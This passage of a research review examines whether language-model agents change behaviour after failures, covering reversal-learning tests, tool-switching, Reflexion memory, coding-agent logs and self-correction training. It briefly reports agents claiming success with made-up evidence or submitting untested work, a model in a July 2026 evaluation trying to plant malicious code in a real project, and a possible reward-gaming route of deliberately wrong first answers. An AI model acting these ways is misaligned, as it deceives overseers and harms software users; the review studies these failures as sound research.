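
P(good move) = P(legal move) × P(good move, given that it is legal)

Only the first of these went up. Ban and colleagues tested six sets of notes on two collections of positions, and the agent did not choose better among legal moves in any of the twelve combinations, so they deny that it gained a capability. However, it did learn to avoid a failure it had met many times, which is all that FAR requires.

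In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an agent failed 142 of 500 tasks. Of those failures, 115 were followed by at least one other with a very similar description and diagnosis. The run had no comparison without lessons, so it cannot show how many repeats the lessons prevented.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. It took 185 mistakes that agents had made on three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and brought each task back three times. The agent either simply retried or used lessons from its own repair of the mistake, with up to two full attempts per encounter in both conditions. It solved 9.7% of the mistakes (about 18) in all three encounters when it simply retried, and 18.9% (35) when it used the lessons. Even with the lessons, the agent still failed at least once on about four in five mistakes.

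### Changing course after a loss

The tests described so far give the agent some form of stored experience. Psychologists have simpler tests of whether a person changes strategy when something stops working, and researchers have begun to use them on language models without asking the models to reflect.

In reversal learning, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which wins more often, and the odds switch between them at unannounced points. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on this task, with 250 choices per run. The better option won 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, except in some phases when both won half the time. The prompt listed every earlier choice and its result, and included a warning that the odds might change. The model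 had to answer with a single letter.

After a win, all three models chose the same option again more than 93% of the time. After a loss, people switched about half the time, Gemini and GPT-5.2 between 21% and 24% of the time, and DeepSeek less than 4% of the time. When the odds changed in a fixed order, Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose the old option about seven more times before trying the other. People did so about three times, and DeepSeek about twenty. (DeepSeek's figure is higher than the 16 trials for which a phase could last, so the count must continue into later phases.)

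Staying after one loss is often sensible, because even the better option loses one time in five. Leaving aside the even phases, a loss is four times as likely from the worse option, so each one divides the odds of being on the better option by four:

odds after n losses in a row = odds before × (0.2 / 0.8)ⁿ

A player who is 95% sure of being on the better option should still be 83% sure after one loss and 54% sure after two. After three, the player should be only 23% sure and should switch. People who switch after half of their losses may switch too readily, but DeepSeek's behaviour is much harder to justify.

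The total number of wins is a poor measure of any of this. Random choices would win 125 of the 250 trials on average, and GPT-5.2 won 120 in the fixed order and 131 in a random one. Good play added few wins because the program moved to the next phase as soon as the player had settled on the target option. Wang and colleagues also found that the models kept choosing the old option for longer when the order was random, but lost less by doing so. Their definition may explain this, because in the random order about a quarter of the changes lead back, by way of an even phase, to the option that was best before, and staying with it is then correct.

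Language models can sometimes use one error to correct their other answers. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used a task in which four nonsense words each call for "left" or "right", and a hidden change flips all four answers at once. A player who grasps this can correct the other three words after getting one wrong. Models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in some sessions, but less often than people. Among open models, the larger ones did so more often. In the sessions where models made this inference, accuracy rose from almost zero on the first trial after the change to about 80% on the next. However, the researchers selected these sessions by their accuracy on that next trial, which partly explains the jump.

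### Tools that stop working

An error message from a tool is an unambiguous signal, unlike a lost bet. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of tools for finding meeting times. The groups did the same job under different names, and only one group worked at any time. Over 90 requests, the group that worked changed up to three times without notice, and a call to any other group returned only an error. The agents kept their full history and could reason between calls, but were not told to reflect.

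The table gives the percentage of requests completed after the second change point, over 16 runs per model. At that point, the program either kept the second group working, switched back to the first, or switched to a third group that had never worked.

| Model | No change | Back to the first group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
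| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

Every model did worst when it had to find a tool group that had never worked before. GPT-5.5 did best here because it often called tools from several groups for the same request. In six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 also did this and completed 99% of requests with the third group.

DeepSeek tended to stay with one group of tools. In one run, it chose the first group at the start and ignored every later change. It called a calendar tool, noted that it had failed, and tried another tool from the same group. Then it wrote "All failed.", took a time from a time-zone tool instead, drafted the email and wrote "Done." It did this for all 25 requests after the change, varying only the names and dates. It noticed the failure every time but never concluded that it should try a different group.

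A clearer message did not help. When a broken tool reported that it was temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek adapted no better than before, though Ye ran this version only a few times. An instruction to reuse whatever had just worked, and to switch groups at once after a failure, had a large effect on the same two models. Ye measured it by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change:

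Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

With the instruction, GPT-5.5's Φ rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. Most of GPT-5.5's gain was in efficiency. An agent that always calls one working tool and one broken one can complete every request, but after three changes its Φ is only ½ × ½ × ½, or about 0.13. DeepSeek's improvement was more substantial, although its Φ rose less. In one run with the instruction, it tried all three groups within a single request, found the one that worked and used only that group for the next nine requests.

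A broken tool may give no sign of failure. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models plausible but false tool results. The models adopted 68% of the false results from web searches, sometimes after questioning the result or stating the correct answer in their reasoning.

### Why a recorded failure can invite a repeat

Agents often recover from errors within a task. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered unaided from 76.0% of later errors that were the same type as an earlier error in the task, and from 47.5% of those that were a different type. They may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may be easy to recover from every time.

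Very small models show an opposite tendency. When a tool call fails, most agent programs add both the call and the error message to the prompt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how this changes the probability π that the model writes the same call again. With C as the prompt before the attempt, a as the failed call and o as the error message, the benefit of the record is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

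G is positive if the model learns from the failure. It was negative for all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The probability of choosing the failed call from four candidates rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. The effect was still 83% as large. The models were mostly copying text already in the prompt, and the information that the call had failed made little difference. Models of this size are far weaker than GPT-5.5 or even Qwen3-32B, and the copying effect shrank as the models grew, so it may be minor in large ones. Copying still raises a problem for reflections, which often name the action the agent should avoid.

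### Reflection in materials discovery

Reflection changed agents' behaviour much more in simulated materials discovery. In the benchmark *MADE* (2026), an agent searches for new stable compounds with a limited number of queries. It proposes a structure, gets that structure's formation energy from a simulation, and then chooses the next one. In *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, Tan, Tsang and Qian ran a ReAct agent for eight episodes in each of 30 chemical systems, giving it reflections from its earlier episodes.

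Reflection raised the yield by 4.6 new stable materials per episode with Qwen3-30B-Instruct and by 6.5 with the larger Qwen3.5-122B. The yield also rose across episodes, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence that memory, rather than luck, caused the gain. The setting may suit reflection unusually well because an energy value shows how close a failed proposal came, whereas a failed purchase on WebShop shows very little. If the episodes in a system build on one another, a reflection can also carry facts about that system, much as Reflexion's agent could carry the location of the lamp.

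With reflections in the prompt, the agents concentrated their queries on families of compounds that were stable or nearly stable, and covered fewer compositions. This helped in the systems they searched. Where stable compounds are rarer, an agent could settle on a mediocre family too early and miss a better one, though Tan and colleagues did not test such a case directly. They also found that the acting model sometimes did not follow its own reflections.

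A biological experiment offers some evidence that numerical results can redirect an agent. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026), an agent looked for treatments that visibly change cells. It made 53.4% more discoveries when it could revise its hypotheses using earlier results than when it relied on its training alone. The experiment compared feedback with no feedback, so written reflection may not have contributed to the gain.

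## What agent logs and reasoning traces show

An agent's log records each reflection next to the actions that followed it. A researcher can see from the log whether the agent repeated an explanation, changed it, or acted against it. Logs are weaker evidence about causes, because they don't show what the agent would have done with a different reflection.

### Measuring repeated reflections

Dixit and colleagues went back to existing logs of a Reflexion agent built on GPT-3.5, which had up to 15 trials at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. In 50 of these tasks, the agent wrote at least one reflection. To find out whether its reflections changed over time, they defined a Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR), the share of reflections after the first that nearly duplicate an earlier one. For reflections r₁ to rₙ on the same task,

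RRR = (number of rᵢ with i ≥ 2 and sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i) / (n − 1)

Here sim compares the characters of two texts and gives 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose an agent writes five reflections, and the third nearly repeats the first and the fifth nearly repeats the second. Two of the four reflections after the first are near-copies, so RRR is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call the agent's memory "frozen" when RRR is 0.5 or more.

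By this measure, memory froze in 16 of the 50 tasks. Those tasks took 7.6 trials on average, compared with 1.5 for the others, and RRR was strongly correlated with the number of trials (a rank correlation of 0.81). Part of this correlation is automatic, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection never writes a second one that could repeat the first.

RRR also doesn't measure whether a reflection is true. An agent that wrote "the lamp is on desk 1" after every trial would have an RRR of 1, even if the lamp was there. Dixit and colleagues therefore checked the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen tasks and found that none named the object that the task was about. The worst case was the coffee-machine task mentioned earlier, in which the agent pursued a tomato instead of a mug for 14 trials. In some other tasks, the reflections named the right destination but the wrong object.

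### Ignoring a reflection or obeying a false one

An agent can repeat a failure because it ignores a good reflection, such as a note of where the lamp is, or because it follows a bad one. In Dixit and colleagues' account of the coffee-machine task, the agent followed its reflections. Urging an agent to follow its reflections more closely would help in the first case but do harm in the second.

To test whether the stored reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen tasks and wiped the agent's memory before every trial. The agent solved two of the tasks on the first trial, though with memory it had needed seven trials for one and eight for the other. It failed the other 14 in all ten trials. They conclude that false reflections had held the agent back in the two tasks, and that the other 14 were beyond the model whatever its memory contained. If so, the memory usually froze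 because the agent couldn't do the task.

The evidence that memory harmed the agent is less direct than it looks. In the original runs, the agent's first trial also began with an empty memory and failed, so the later success without memory must be partly due to luck or some other difference between the runs. Memory may still have hurt. If the agent had an even chance of success on each trial without memory, five more failures in a row would happen by chance only one time in 32. Rerunning each task several times, with and without memory, would give a much better estimate of memory's effect.

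The conclusion that the other 14 tasks were beyond the agent is also doubtful, because the original agent may have solved them. The paper lists between 2 and 14 trials to solve each frozen task in the original logs, and these numbers add up to 121, the total number of reflections. An agent that had up to 15 trials but wrote only two reflections presumably succeeded on its third. Yet the same table lists none of the 16 tasks as solved.

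One possible explanation is a numbering mix-up. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the names of the game files. If those files were in a different order from the logs, they would have compared the reflections with the wrong tasks, and the agent with the tomato might have had a tomato task. This would explain why none of the 121 reflections matched, and why, in the reruns, the agent failed tasks it seems to have solved before. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but comparing the reflections with the task descriptions in the original logs would show whether it did.

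### Giving the agent a list of its failed actions

Dixit and colleagues then tried to prevent false diagnoses by first having a program search the log for every action that got the reply "Nothing happens" and every action the agent had repeated in a loop. They listed these failures in the reflection prompt and instructed the model to explain them without inventing its own interpretation.

With this list, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, including the two it had solved with its memory wiped. The third was to examine a mug under a desk lamp, which it did on the fourth trial after searching for another lamp. With a simpler prompt that only asked the model to quote the failed step before explaining it, the agent solved just the first two.

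The new prompt also included a restatement of the task and a request for the exact names of objects and places. These additions alone could account for much of the rise from 0% to 86%, so the experiment does not show how much the list of failures contributed.

On HumanEval, the agent's memory had frozen on four of the 23 problems that Dixit and colleagues analysed. For these four, the same method gave the model the failing test and the type of error. The agent solved two of them before the change and two after, gaining one problem and losing another. Average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent now solved two problems on its first trial and so wrote no reflections for them. On the other two, RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00, although every reflection mentioned the error.

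In a rerun of the 16 household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, all 142 of the model's reflections named the right object, but it solved only two tasks, and its average RRR was still 0.53. It also made a new kind of mistake. It wrote its reflections as numbered lists of advice, and in one task it entered this planning text as commands for nine trials in a row, each time getting the reply "Nothing happens".

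Dixit and colleagues attribute both frozen memory and false diagnoses to vague feedback. Memory froze in 82% of the WebShop tasks they analysed (55 of 67) and 32% of the ALFWorld tasks, but in only 17% of the HumanEval problems, where the feedback is more specific. This pattern fits their argument, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

The HotpotQA figures in the same table are not comparable with those for ALFWorld and WebShop. The 46% "frozen" rate is the share of HotpotQA questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven trials. The 0.059 in the RRR column is the rate at which it corrected a wrong answer from one trial to the next. The 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop are rates of repetition, where a higher number is worse, but the paper compares them with the 5.9% for HotpotQA as if all three were correction rates.

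### How often web agents repeat a failed action

Newer agents also get stuck, even when they can see the result of every action. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 149 tasks across ten mock websites. When the sites were working normally, 58.4% of runs contained at least two identical actions in a row.

The researchers then changed the sites so that some buttons needed a double click and a single click only selected them. The share of runs with identical actions in a row rose to 96.0%, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. The share of task checkpoints the agents passed fell from about 54% to 26%, while human testers still passed all of them.

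In another version, a notice on the page explained the new rule, but 96.6% of runs still contained repeats, and the checkpoint score rose only from 26% to 31%. The agents' prompt may have contributed to the problem. Its instructions after a failed action were to try another way of identifying the button or to adjust the coordinates, which doesn't help when the button needs a double click.

An agent may repeat an action for a good reason, such as scrolling twice because the page is long. In an experiment where 35% of actions were made to fail at random, trying again was often the right response, and 83.2% of runs contained repeats. Repeating the same action many times in a row is much stronger evidence that an agent is stuck.

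*BrowserForge* (2026) used a stricter definition, counting a loop only if the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. This happened in 29% of runs. In another 22%, the agent pressed the back button three or more times, often scrolling in between. Going back suggests the agent noticed a dead end, but it did not settle on a new plan afterward.

### What coding agents do after a mistake

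*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of coding agents' logs, distinguishes agents that repeat themselves from agents that change course for the wrong reason. It covers 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs from seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, each in three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people checked every one.

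For each of the 1,184 failed runs, the researchers marked the error that decided the outcome and the later point after which the agent never recovered. The table shows what the agent mostly did from that later point on.

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
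| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Stopped soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Wrong repairs were more common than plain repetition and used up more steps. Many of the agents that made wrong repairs had noticed a failure but explained it incorrectly, then acted on that explanation.

In one run, a Gemini agent had to create a shared directory. It used "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then entered a two-part command to create the directory without sudo and, if that worked, use sudo to add a user group. The same message came back. Because the second part runs only if the first succeeds, the message was evidence that the directory now existed. The agent read it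 as another refusal and eventually built everything in the wrong place.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, usually within about five steps. Agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before the point of no return. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on acting on an error than on seeing it.

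That contrast partly results from how the stages are defined. A successful run has no point of no return, so the agent had the whole run to respond. In the failed runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step. Visible signs of failure often came even later. One GPT-5 agent tried to enter a project folder, got no error message when the command failed, and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, 21 steps after the failed command.

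Even a separate model had trouble noticing such failures as they happened. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a log and asked whether the run could no longer succeed. It was right 82% of the time when it said yes, but it identified at most 28.8% of the runs that could no longer succeed. It did better when also given the task's main requirements, which suggests that an agent needs to keep checking its work against the original request.

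None of these figures shows how often a correct diagnosis led to a new approach, because the researchers did not label diagnoses and changes of approach separately. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), a study of three agents that fix software bugs, links success to abandoning unproductive searches, but an agent could abandon a search with or without working out why it was failing.

### When words and actions differ

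Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, checked whether agents act on what they write. In 120 logs from three bug-fixing agents (RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands), they labelled how each thought related to the action after it. For example, a thought and action were aligned if the agent wrote that it needed to see where a function was used and then searched for that function.

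Misalignment was rare, but it was strongly associated with failure or higher costs. In failed runs, the agent also more often repeated an action or wrote one fix after another without testing any of them. In successful runs, it moved between exploring the code, explaining the problem, writing a fix and running tests. These are correlations, and a hard bug could cause both the repetition and the failure. The sample was also small, with only about ten successful runs per agent.

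Written reflection can be more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labelled 32 runs of SWE-agent, another bug-fixing agent, half of them successful. Reflection made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones. This doesn't show that reflection caused the failures, because an agent in trouble has more to reflect on. But an overseer can't take a thoughtful final message as a sign of success.

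In one failed run, the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its changes, noted that it could not run the server it needed for the test, and submitted the changes anyway. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, where an agent recognises a limit but still submits, in four of the 16 failed runs and one of the 16 successful ones.

Simulations of a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute showed a much more serious gap between judgement and action. In the incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in simulated replays, even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The replays did not test a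 reflection method.

### Reasoning models that check their own answers

Reasoning models reflect without being asked to. After reaching an answer, they often write "wait" or "let me check" and go over the problem again. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight models, ranging in size from MiMo-7B to the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

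Kang and colleagues used another language model to mark each possible final answer in a solution. They counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection, then compared the two answers. They called a reflection "confirmatory" if both answers were right or both were the same wrong answer, and "corrective" if a wrong answer became right.

More than 90% of reflections confirmed the model's first answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflections used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers.

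These figures make reflection look less useful than it may be. A model can correct an answer only if the answer is wrong, and each correct solution may add several harmless confirmations to the count. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model fixes. If first answers have accuracy A and reflection adds g, that share is at least

g / (1 − A)

If 80% of a model's first answers were right, for example, a gain of 3 points would mean that it fixed at least 15% of its errors. By the break-even condition, it would also have to keep nearly all its right answers. That would be a respectable result for a model relying only on its own judgement.

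The definition also leaves out any checking before the first complete answer. If a model makes a mistake halfway through a calculation and starts the line again, Kang and colleagues count the correction as ordinary reasoning. This exclusion could help explain their odd finding that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. On hard problems, the first complete answer comes later, so more of the checking may already have happened.

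Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from examples of reflection. They took long solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of each, cut off after the first through sixth appearances of that answer. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set of versions, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain (3.75 points) came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from later reflection. Training on longer solutions seems to have made the models better at solving problems rather than at correcting themselves, perhaps by showing them several routes to the same answer.

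Since most reflections changed nothing, the researchers also tried stopping the model once it had produced a few plausible answers. This used 24.5% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%. That loss is about as large as the whole gain from reflection, so stopping early also removed some useful corrections.

### Turning reflection down

Counting corrections cannot show how a model would do if it reflected less. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, tested this by changing the model's internal activity while it wrote. They marked a step as reflection if it contained phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check". They then took the lists of numbers that represent the start of each step inside the model, and subtracted the average for ordinary steps from the average for reflection steps:

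d = mean(z over reflection steps) − mean(z over other steps)

Adding a multiple of this difference at the start of each new step makes the model more or less likely to reflect:

z′ = z + λd

A negative λ discourages reflection and a positive λ encourages it. The table gives accuracy, averaged over ten runs, without any change and with the strongest reported suppression of reflection (λ = −0.96). The first two models are smaller ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

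| Test | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.1 → 88.3 | 95.2 → 95.1 | 96.5 → 96.4 |
| MATH-500 | 86.0 → 82.1 | 91.4 → 89.2 | 93.1 → 92.7 |
| Accounting | 56.5 → 50.1 | 77.8 → 78.5 | 88.5 → 89.3 |
| Computer science | 87.3 → 79.6 | 95.0 → 95.2 | 96.7 → 96.6 |
| Formal logic | 62.1 → 60.5 | 92.6 → 91.8 | 95.7 → 96.3 |

Suppressing reflection barely reduced QwQ-32B's performance, and Yan and colleagues conclude that much reflection is redundant, especially in stronger models. But the suppression did not remove reflection entirely. QwQ-32B still used between 68% and 89% of its usual tokens, so it may have dropped its least useful checks and kept the others.

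The smallest model is a clear exception, losing 7.7 points on computer science and 6.4 on accounting. Kang and colleagues also studied this model, and none of the models in their study gained more than 3.5 points from reflecting after the first answer. The tests differ, but suppression also affects checks made before the first answer, so we would expect a larger loss if some of the most useful checks happen then. Tsui found that adding "Wait" after a planted error led many models to correct it, which also supports this explanation.

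Encouraging extra reflection raised accuracy by at most 0.9 points and increased token use by 15% to 185%. Yan and colleagues also found that the small model's word choices were less certain just before it reflected than before other steps. Unprompted reflection therefore seems to be partly a response to uncertainty. This would explain why answers with a lot of reflection are wrong more often, because harder questions produce both more uncertainty and more errors.

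The small model's loss of accuracy on MATH-500 depended on how hard the question was for it. On questions it usually got right, suppressing the extra reflection lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 94.8%. On those it got right between 50% and 80% of the time, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.2%, although there were only 41 such questions. On the hardest questions, it scored about 12% either way.

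## Trials of ways to make reflection change behaviour

Researchers have tried to improve several of the steps between an agent's failure and its taking a different action. Some change only the program around the model, while others train the model to revise its answers or recover from errors.

Nearly all of these trials report higher scores, but most of the methods tested also give the agent extra attempts, computation or training. Only a few trials check whether the text of the reflection caused the improvement, by comparing it with retries without reflection or with an altered reflection.

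### Noticing a stall during the trial

A Reflexion agent reflects only after a trial has failed, by which time it may have spent dozens of steps opening the same cabinets. In *ReflexGrad*, Kadu and Krishnan (2025) moved reflection into the trial. After every step, a language model rates the agent's progress from 0 to 10. Every third step, the model makes a small revision to the agent's written instructions, based on the last three steps. If five scores in a row fall below 4, the program treats the agent as stuck, and the model diagnoses the cause and writes a plan with one to three subgoals. The program then blocks further revisions for five steps so that the agent can carry out the plan.

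In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to heat a tomato and tried to use the stove. After several low scores in a row, it wrote that heating requires a microwave, went to the microwave and completed the task.

Kadu and Krishnan tested the parts separately on the 134 ALFWorld tasks, with at most 15 steps per task and no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives success rates averaged over ten runs.

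| Version | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 46.3% | 35.1% |
| Diagnosis after a stall | 53.0% | 42.5% |
| Small regular revisions | 69.4% | 61.2% |
| Both | 88.1% | 75.4% |

The diagnosis added 14 to 19 points on top of the small revisions, at least about twice what it added alone. It also required extra model calls, but these do not seem to explain the whole gain. With Qwen3-8B, Tree of Thoughts, a search method that weighs several possible actions at each step, solved 69.7% of tasks with a worked example and about the same number of calls (100 per task). However, ReflAct, in which the agent reflects on its state and goal as it acts, solved 80.6% with one worked example and only about ten calls.

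None of these comparisons shows that it matters when the agent reflects. An agent that wrote a diagnosis every few steps, stuck or not, might do just as well. In the slides for a July 2026 talk, *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, Kadu and Krishnan list two controls that would test this as still to be run, one with a fixed schedule and one with random timing. When they varied the settings, including how many low scores trigger a diagnosis, GPT-5's success rate stayed between 84.3% and 88.1%. They take this as a sign of robustness, but one would expect the same result if timing mattered little. They also did not test replacing the diagnosis with neutral text.

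The remaining failures show that diagnosing a mistake does not supply missing information needed to correct it. In one run, Qwen3-8B failed 33 tasks, and in 21 of them it could not identify which appliance to use. It could write that the food was not heating up, but not that it should try the microwave.

### Requiring evidence for a lesson

Another proposal is to have the agent cite the part of the log that supports each lesson. In the mug example, for the lesson "the lamp is on desk 1", it could cite the game's list of objects on that desk. The agent also at one point believed there was a lamp on desk 2, but nothing in the log would have supported a lesson saying so.

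Most systems have no such check. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls validation "the missing gate" between writing a memory and using it. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agents that handle images as well as text, found that many systems have no usable way to trace a memory back to its evidence. It suggests that each memory should carry a short record of where it came from, how the system produced it and what supports it.

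The evidence that this would change behaviour is indirect. The list of failed actions that Dixit and colleagues gave their agent improved its reflections, but the agent solved only one more task than it had with its memory wiped. *MemChain* (2026) tested links that mark which records support, update or contradict one another, in a system that answers questions about long conversations. Removing the links lowered accuracy by 14 points, but the test measures recall, and the agent has no failure to learn from.

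*Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) describes a system in which Qwen3.6-27B stores lessons about spatial reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points without the lessons, and by 5.5 points when the model reflected knowing only its reward. Lessons based on so little information may therefore be worse than none, although the two-point difference could be due to chance.

Citations would probably catch invented facts more easily than bad reasoning. The coding agent that misread "sudo: not found" as a refusal of permission could have cited the real error message to support its false conclusion. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can still overlook a well-supported lesson.

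### Testing a lesson at the decision it came from

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, built a system called Anchor that checks whether a lesson affects the agent's choices before storing it:

1. After each task, the model picks out up to five important steps, judges whether each action was good or bad, and writes a lesson about it.
2. The program restores the prompt from that step and measures how likely the model is to choose each available action, with and without the lesson.
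3. It discards the lesson if the probabilities barely change.
4. It also discards the lesson if they change in the wrong direction. A lesson from a good action has to make that action more likely and the model's first choice. A lesson from a bad action has to make it less likely or put a different action first.

Anchor measures the size of the change as

M = ½ D(P ‖ P̄) + ½ D(Pₘ ‖ P̄)

P and Pₘ are the action probabilities without and with the lesson, P̄ is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. M is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and 1 if the two sets have no action in common. The threshold is 0.05 for lessons from good actions and 0.12 for lessons from bad ones. If the model gives two actions equal probability, a lesson from a bad action has to cut that action's probability from 50% to about 13% to pass.

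Yin and colleagues measured 2,785 lessons from ALFWorld in this way. Most had almost no effect, but some lessons about mistakes made the model more likely to repeat those mistakes. This could be a form of the copying that Gumaan found in very small models.

The agent then attempted new tasks with the stored lessons. The table gives its success rate with Qwen3.5-27B.

| Lessons stored | ALFWorld success |
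|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All | 73.4% |
| Those with a large enough effect | 74.9% |
| Those with a large effect in the right direction | 96.3% |
| The same, but only from good actions | 86.8% |
| The same, but only from bad actions | 83.8% |

Filtering by size alone gained only 1.5 points over storing everything, while adding the direction test gained another 21. This suggests many of the influential lessons were bad. Lessons about mistakes helped, but no more than lessons about what had gone well.

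The test set has 402 tasks, three times the usual number overall and of each type, so it is probably the usual 134 tasks run three times. Even then, a gap of more than 20 points would be far too large to be chance. Anchor's unfiltered version, which stored every lesson, was also a weak baseline. Reflexion solved 91.8% of the same tasks, so Anchor's lead over it was much smaller. With the older Qwen2.5-14B, Anchor solved 87.1% and the next best method 72.6%.

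Anchor's replay is one of the most direct checks in this literature of whether a particular lesson changes a particular choice. But it compares the lesson with an empty space, so it would also count a change that any text in that space could have caused. Anchor also stored 41% fewer lessons than the unfiltered version. Deleting the same number at random would show how much of the gain came from the shorter list alone.

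The ALFWorld test can also miss changes in behaviour because, to save computation, it uses only the first token of each action, which is usually the verb. "Go to desk 1" and "go to drawer 1" start with the same word, so a lesson such as "the lamp is on desk 1" could change where the agent goes and still score close to zero. Some lessons that seemed to have no effect may have been like this. This limitation matters less here than it would in Reflexion, because Anchor uses its lessons in different tasks.

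The test also does not check whether a lesson is true. The same model writes the lesson and judges whether the action was a mistake, so if it blames the wrong action, a false lesson that steers it away from that action will pass the test.

### Why correction examples can teach trivial edits

Changing the program cannot help much if the model is poor at revising. An obvious remedy is to fine-tune it on examples of correction, each consisting of a question x, a wrong answer y₁ and a right answer y₂. Training then raises the probability of the right answer given the other two:

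log M(y₂ | x, y₁)

Training a model on wrong answers paired with corrections can fail because the right answer often repeats most of the wrong one. If a 200-word solution and its correction differ in only five words, a model that copies the wrong solution unchanged gets more than 97% of the words right, so training may teach it to copy and make small edits. The wrong answers in the examples may also differ from the mistakes the model makes after training, in which case it has had little practice correcting them.

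Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers instead of showing it examples, avoids the second problem because the model trains on its own attempts. But it can fail in a similar way. If the reward depends on the final answer, the model can get it by improving its first answer and then repeating it, which works as well on the training questions as learning to correct mistakes.

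Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method called SCoRe to prevent this. In its first stage, the model earns a reward for a right second answer, but pays a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It therefore has to improve the revision. In the second stage, the penalty is much weaker and both answers earn rewards, plus a bonus for improvement:

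bonus = α (r(y₂) − r(y₁))

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. The bonus is α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 for repeating an answer. If α is large, a model could in principle get more reward by deliberately giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it. That did not happen, as first answers improved too. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, as percentages of all problems.

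| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| After SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

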